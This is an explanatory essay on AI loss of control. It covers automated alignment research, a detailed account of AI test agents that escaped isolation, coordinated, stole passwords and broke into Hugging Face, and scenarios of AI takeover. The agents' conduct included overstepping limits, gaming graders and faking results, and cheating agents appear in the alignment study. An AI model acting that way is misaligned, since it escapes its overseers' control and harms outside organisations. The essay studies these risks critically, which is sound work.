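The calculation treats any model that passes its check as fully trustworthy and the checks as independent. But a dangerous model that passed one check would run the next, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence could make errors compound. They also had to instruct their models to misbehave, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from planning a real one. The percentages are best used to compare tasks, not to forecast results for a superintelligence.

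### AI systems that do safety research

People could also hand some of the work of making AI safe to AI systems. In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and invented facts (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They gave each problem to five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results.

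Chen and colleagues measured a method's gain on each test as a fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents never saw. The benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not work well beyond it.

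Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best one, while the people submitted ideas that they couldn't test and revise. It does show that agents can search for solutions cheaply, since they cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

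The monitors caught some agents cheating, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score or by hiding a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for this reason. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitors may have missed some cases.

In most of these experiments, a strong model repaired a much weaker one, whereas people supervising a superintelligence would be the weaker side. Chen and colleagues also ran an early trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 agents trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the agents brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. But people had already chosen the problems and decided how to measure them.

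### Work that people cannot check

Finding out whether a superintelligence is safe involves questions with no agreed test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Experts agree on whether someone has done a crisp task correctly. People can also judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but on others they consistently err in the same direction.

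Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI systems doing research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if they had no hidden aims. One reason is that training mainly removes the mistakes people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and training removes 95 of the obvious errors but only one of the subtle ones. Its work now contains 14 errors instead of 110, so reviewers will trust it more, but they will probably miss nine of the 14.

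Another reason is that a lot of evidence can depend on one assumption. A hundred experiments might all find that a model behaves well, but if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, all of them could be misleading. Agents with the same weights and training are also likely to make the same mistakes. Reviewers would have to judge how much the results depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate solve this problem.

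Human scientists make such errors too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned because of experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. They could correct the mistake because it did no great harm, but people who misjudge a superintelligence might not get the chance to correct theirs.

Bowkis and colleagues identify two main approaches. Developers could train agents on work that people can check and hope that good behaviour carries over to work that people can't check, or they could use methods such as debate to improve people's judgement. Both approaches face the evaluation problem that Genewein and colleagues describe, because somebody still has to find out whether the method worked.

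AI systems are hard to supervise partly because they produce too much to read, but also because some of their work can't be checked by comparison. Burns and colleagues worried in 2023 about a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of code. Genewein and colleagues now cite a case in which AI translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 1,250 hours to read it. Programmers can check such a translation by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, but no such comparison exists for a new theory of how to keep a superintelligence safe.

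To score a supervisor, experimenters need to know the right answer, so every experiment described here uses questions that somebody or some program can already answer. The researchers also created the gap in ability artificially, by withholding a story from the supervisor, using a smaller model as the supervisor or recruiting people who didn't know the subject. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a superintelligence, but one that succeeds may do so only because the gap was small or of a kind that is easy to overcome.

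Researchers can make the test more realistic by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model then check the result. As models overtake the experts, this becomes impossible in one field after another. Researchers could still use problems whose answers a program can verify or later events will reveal, but a supervisor who does well on those might still fail on questions whose answers no one can ever check.

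## Loss of control in working systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Both companies published accounts of the attack, and outside investigators read the agents' records, so the case shows in unusual detail how people can lose control of a working system and get it back.

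### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but let them install software from a shared internal service.

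Many of the tasks may have been impossible. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators estimate that the intended way of breaking in doesn't work for 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

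On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used the shared service to leave a request for help, and other agents found it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed its notes to a successor with a larger computing budget, and the successor then coordinated projects involving hundreds of other agents.

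About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face. On 10 July, one of them found and shared working Hugging Face passwords that people had left exposed online. Over the next two days, the agents combined such passwords with flaws in Hugging Face's software to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

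The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked, while about 30% were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

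Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One continued anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. A search of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

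Agents also faked results in about 7% of their own records, all of them small trials of a technique for fooling the automatic grader. The investigators found little sign of attempts to deceive people, although some agents gave Hugging Face innocent-looking descriptions of malicious files.

These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. The three of them could not have read all the records themselves, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them, which is a practical example of the evaluation problem.

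### How long people took to notice

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | Staff traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue |
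| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had administrator access, closed that route and rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet, a day after testing resumed | OpenAI did not intervene |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 19 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network | An alert led OpenAI to start ending the tests |

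Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, 12 days after they had got back onto the internet. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked for some stolen passwords to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

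Hugging Face did better, using AI to pick out the attack from its security data and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work. It then used an open model on its own computers.

The attack had weakened before Hugging Face locked the agents out. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. So people can't take full credit for containing the attack, and it might have gone further if those agents had kept running.

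### Other cases in 2026

AI tests that year affected outside organisations besides Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes a similar failure at Anthropic. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported further cases at OpenAI in September.

| Case | What the systems did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
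| Anthropic's misconfigured tests, from April | Claude models broke into three real organisations, and a malicious program from one model ran on 15 computers | Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July |
| US government websites, summer | OpenAI's agents probed the sites | OpenAI disclosed this in September |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | An agent got around internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a wider pause |

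The September case is the smallest of these, but it happened less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent another escape. OpenAI stopped the September run before announcing the wider pause, whereas in June its staff let the test continue.

### Which kinds of control failed

Behavioural boundaries were the clearest failure among Aguirre's five requirements for meaningful control. The agents got past the barriers separating them from one another, the block on internet access and then the repaired version of the shared service. OpenAI had created some of the weaknesses itself, such as a password that many agents shared, and others were previously unknown software flaws.

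Comprehensibility failed because nobody read the agents' plans in time, even though the agents stated them in plain English. OpenAI has since extended automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, after using the incident to improve its methods. It has also found that its model's written reasoning became harder to monitor, which could weaken this safeguard.

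People could override some of the agents' decisions. Hugging Face cancelled passwords and rebuilt its servers, while OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Neither could undo the copying of private data. The incident reveals little about whether people could change the agents' goals, because OpenAI shut the agents down instead of giving them new instructions. The agents did take on new goals from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that when one agent hesitated to run unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's servers, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

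Emergency shutdown worked, though slowly. OpenAI began ending the tests after investigating the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models. On 29 July they found one more version still running. Some of the agents that Hugging Face had locked out treated the errors as a temporary fault and waited for the service to recover. A system that understood what was happening and wanted to continue would be much harder to shut down.

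### Pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and locked away its weights. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and had delayed its largest planned training run for longer, starting it on 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

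OpenAI's pause in September was broader, covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. It set no date, and it decides for itself when it has met this condition. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

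Anthropic also committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. How much this helps depends on what the evaluators are allowed to examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to check whether the developer's remedies would work. The July investigation did neither, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave both out.

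### Early signs or ordinary failures

In a personal essay on the EA Forum, Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and added that it might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". The agents' conduct matches part of the theory of instrumental goals, since they collected passwords, computing access and administrator powers that nobody had asked them to seek. Some had no clear idea how these would help but expected them to be useful to the group.

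The agents were less attached to survival than we might expect from the theory. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chances on the test or end their runs early, because the results might help the others. I find this more worrying than reassuring. Switching off one agent achieves little if it has already passed on what it knows, and an agent that doesn't mind being switched off may still help a group that is out of control.

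Many security specialists see a more familiar kind of failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and independence were new, and that the main lessons are old ones, such as isolating any computer that runs untrusted code and limiting the access each password gives. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on OpenAI's poor monitoring and missed warnings. On this view, the result is stronger evidence about OpenAI than about AI, because OpenAI gave persistent hacking programs impossible tasks, removed their safeguards and ignored the alarms.

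This explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common as training went on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI blames alignment as much as security, because better barriers would have contained this tendency without removing it.

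This behavior also depended heavily on circumstances. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software its customers use, which suggests that they had no fixed tendency to break out. But even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the first working passwords and shared them with the rest.

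The incident is good evidence that a capable system may knowingly go beyond its limits when this seems to help with its task, which is one premise of the argument about superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because these agents were trying to get a high test score, misunderstood the grader and got in one another's way. Developers may also learn to train the tendency out.

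People stopped the agents, but that is not very reassuring either. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, wrote down their plans, and used a service so heavily that it crashed. A more capable system might do none of these things. People also know only about the cases they have noticed, so there may be others.

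## Scenarios of lost control and what experts expect

People regained control of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and nobody has yet seen people permanently lose control of a machine. We therefore have to reason through scenarios to see how that might happen, and ask people who follow the field how likely it is. Both kinds of evidence rest on judgement. A scenario is most useful when it spells out each step, because readers can then see which one they doubt.

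### A sudden takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, starts from the same view.

1. A company trains a machine whose goals nobody wrote and nobody can read from its weights.
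2. AI systems take over AI research, and within months or a few years they produce a machine far more capable than people.
3. The machine's goals differ from the intended ones, and it hides this while people could still correct it.
4. It gets copies of itself, money and helpers beyond its developer's reach.
5. It overpowers everyone, perhaps with technology that people did not foresee.
6. People die, either because the machine wants to prevent them from building a rival or as a side effect of what it does with the planet.

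Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a machine would defeat people. They argue that a beginner who plays Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict who will win. However, Stockfish starts with a full set of pieces, while a program loose on the internet would still depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people run, so the fifth step is the most open to doubt. Stuart Russell told NDTV in November 2026 that such machines might turn off the sun for a few days or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Known physics offers no practical way to do either, and nobody can check an argument that relies on discoveries yet to be made.

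Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, expects a takeover by more familiar means. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) list hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. They also argue that the attack on Hugging Face went almost as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. These differences are large, because those two traits are what would turn a break-in into a takeover.

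An AI could take over without causing human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in scattered places and can adapt to severe disruption, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why survival and recovery would fail everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would kill any survivors. That answer holds only if the superintelligence has both a reason and the means to do so.

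### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any machine rebelling. It starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

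If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that didn't. Wages would make up less of the economy, so governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from citizens, and would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil income, which often neglect their populations. People normally use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for laws that restrain companies. They couldn't do this if the economy, the state and the culture all gradually stopped serving people at the same time.

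Russell told NDTV that people would also lose the ability to take the work back. The less thinking they do, the weaker their skills become and the more they depend on machines.

People probably would not let the process run to the end while they still had votes, property and the law. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on younger people's labour. Norway has remained a democracy despite its enormous oil revenues, although it had strong institutions before it found the oil. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that handing over decisions does not in itself disempower people, so long as they keep a realistic way of reversing it. Researchers could watch for this scenario by tracking labour's share of income or the number of decisions that officials can still overturn.

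### A coup with obedient machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about machines that do exactly what they are told. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that would-be dictators have always needed help from other people, who could refuse, and that machines trained to obey would remove this check. In August 1991, for example, an attempted coup in the Soviet Union collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

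They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that an army or government later buys. Or a few people at a leading company could keep the best systems for hacking, planning and weapons design to themselves. In each case, a small group uses capable machines to do work that once required many willing people, and seizes power before anyone can stop it.

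The weak point in this scenario is that the group would need machines much better than everyone else's, or machines already in control of the police and army. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world believe that even a small lead would keep growing, because once AI systems do AI research, the best systems improve fastest. But that depends on the returns to research, which economists have been unable to determine, and on rivals not copying or stealing the leader's work.

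This scenario complicates the idea of meaningful human control. People can override or shut down a machine that always obeys, but such a machine also gives its operator a perfectly obedient army. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to inspect them for hidden loyalties, and several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems. But a machine that can refuse illegitimate orders must judge which orders are legitimate, and it could be wrong.

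### Slow adoption under ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate inventing AI methods from the later stages of building products, spreading them, and reorganising work around them. Invention can be fast while the later stages take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took about forty years. Hospitals, courts and power companies have even more reason to adopt AI slowly.

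Slow adoption gives people time to find failures while they are small. Companies can then limit what the systems may do, regulators can require audits, and courts can make someone pay for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine becomes dangerous through the power it has, and that people decide how much power to give it. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

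The agents that attacked Hugging Face make this last claim doubtful, because they gained administrator access that nobody had decided to give them. AI companies are also the quickest to adopt their own products, so caution in hospitals doesn't slow what happens inside an AI laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people dealt with the attack by ordinary means, like cancelling passwords and rebuilding servers.

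### Putting numbers on a chain of steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith estimated how likely AI systems were to take power from people permanently by 2070. He divided this scenario into steps and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Developers become able to build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
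| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing only the two 40% figures in his table to 80% would raise the product to 21%. No experiment has measured either figure, so the calculation is mostly useful for finding where people disagree. It can also mislead, because dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the result when few people are willing to call any step certain, and because a single chain of steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

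### Gorillas and conquistadors

Russell often compares people's position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what a more intelligent species does. People threaten gorillas mostly by clearing forests, which shows that a more capable species can do great harm without meaning to.

The comparison with gorillas fails in important ways. Gorillas did not design people, choose what they learned, test them or control their food supply. Intelligence alone also did not make people dominant. For most of the past 300,000 years, people as clever as we are lived in small groups, and they came to dominate other large animals everywhere only as they accumulated tools, knowledge and numbers. The gap in intelligence therefore does not by itself predict who will be in charge, though this is little comfort, because digital minds can pool what they learn far faster than people can.

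Russell also asks how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Because the question assumes that the machines are more powerful, the only possible answer is that people could not. But the four scenarios differ on whether more intelligent machines would also become more powerful.

The other common comparison is with conquest. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, claim that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about five hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. But tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought on his side, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so their victory is not evidence of what superior intelligence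 can do.

In a 2020 essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that small groups of conquistadors won with fairly modest advantages in technology and experience. Cortés succeeded largely because the Aztecs had enemies who wanted to use him against them. A machine that offered one country or company an advantage over its rivals might gain allies in the same way.

Cortés, however, could get ships, horses and reinforcements from places the Aztecs could not reach, whereas an AI system needs data centres and power lines that people own. Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Norse settlers brought iron weapons to North America around the year 1000 but soon left, and far fewer people cite them as a precedent.

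### Machines as heirs

Some people think a machine takeover need not be a tragedy. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. He later wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, has argued since 2023 that machines will inevitably succeed humans. He reasons that humanity has no single authority that could prevent it, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level. The most intelligent beings would then gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks people can regard the machines as their offspring and take pride in them. On this view, preferring that our own species rule is a prejudice, and every generation gives way to another anyway.

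Succession could be both inevitable and bad, as each person's death is. Sutton's last step also repeats the assumption that intelligence brings power. Parents usually accept being replaced because their children can be happy and care about some of the things they do. If Lerchner is right that computation cannot produce experience, a civilisation of machines might contain nobody who enjoys it. Even conscious machines might spend the future on something no person would value, such as Bostrom's paperclips.

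Another objection is that people have not agreed to be replaced. Parents normally live out their lives before their children replace them, whereas a machine takeover could cut short billions of lives. The comfortable retirement that Moravec imagined for humanity would depend entirely on the machines' goodwill, so it would be safe only if the machines were aligned. People who welcome machine successors therefore have as much reason as anyone to care what goals those machines have.

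### What researchers expect

AI Impacts published the best-known survey of AI researchers, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the answers were collected almost two years earlier, in December 2024, from people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580.

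The typical (median) researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A year earlier, the median was 5%. A quarter of researchers said at least 25%, and a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to 18%.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on related questions for specialists and superforecasters. A team from MIT consulted 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

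| Who answered | Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power, with no date | 10% (median) |
| Specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | about 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| MIT's experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm by 2030, for each of 24 risks | above 10% for 18 of them |

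The MIT team counted more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina did that much damage. A 10% chance of catastrophe in that study is therefore a much milder forecast than a 10% chance of extinction, though news reports often treat such figures as estimates of the same thing.

### How selection and wording change the answers

Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and nobody knows whether worried people were more likely to reply. If half of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, but only a quarter of the others would have, the share among everyone contacted would be about 28%. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less.

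In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI laboratories. One put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and another said it was at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, that safety staff were overrepresented, and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews therefore don't show how common these views are among insiders.

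Wording can matter even more. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 56 years apart. Answers about extinction seem steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says four versions of that question each gave a median of 5% or 10% in 2023.

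Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its question. One concern is that asking for the probability of a disaster encourages people to treat it as a serious possibility, and few will write zero. On a different question, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry, while 11% named malicious use. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

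The Forecasting Research Institute had another wording problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions more than 300 experts. According to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked the experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be ambiguous and would split the panel could also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out.

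In a 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals, Severin Field looked at why experts disagree about AI risk. He found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that AIs with different goals will tend to use the same means. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. The survey can't show which, and its volunteers may not represent the profession. But 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the groups disagree more about whether AI is a tool or an agent than about whether to study the risks.

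The AI Impacts and MIT surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is too small to show how far opinion has moved since 2024.

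*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their answers agree with the researchers' median but don't independently support it, because language models learn from text in which people discuss these estimates.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and public opinion

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. The signatures can't show what share of experts or the public agrees, because a petition records only its supporters. Signing also doesn't imply that someone expects extinction, since they might have signed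 out of fear of unemployment or tyranny.

The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe, or none at all, while 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll by another campaigning group, the AI Policy Institute, in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI. That option combines two policies, and a person could want safety rules without wanting slower progress. These polls are decent evidence that Americans want more caution, but most respondents have no special knowledge of whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

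Scher and colleagues describe a possible ban in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could match that model within the limit in less than two years, so the agreement would also have to restrict research. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

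### Warnings in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with nobody able to stop them. He compared the odds to a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he expects them to be more careful. He also said that any such number is a subjective opinion.

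Two months earlier, in September, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A steady 4% a year would be about 11.5% over three years, so he expected the annual risk to grow. It isn't clear how much his view has changed since, because 15% could also count as a high risk.

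Hinton, after whom the lectures are named, said on 11 November that he found it terrifying that this might happen within 18 months, and that he would say so to a group of government leaders. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) makes clear that he was passing on Christiano's assessment, so the two warnings should not count as independent estimates. Hinton's own estimate, from December 2024, was a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years.

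Later that month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a machine a thousand times more capable than they are. He urged the industry to change course and opposed any "handover" of society to AI.

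Wang's statement is hard to interpret because he is a Meta executive. An executive gains when people believe his products are powerful, but he also invites regulation when he calls them uncontrollable. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, observed that Wang neither offered to slow Meta's work nor asked governments to intervene. The same article quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming and sees the danger in the people who control the technology. The article gives no more evidence for her statement than for Wang's.

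Such testimony is most valuable when others can examine the reasons for it. Christiano cited a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems now do about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He also said that AI had advanced further in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. Separately, he put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he called the data weak. Outsiders can check the freelance results and the mathematics, but not his statement that three METR researchers had spent weeks studying private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but were unable to publish what they found.
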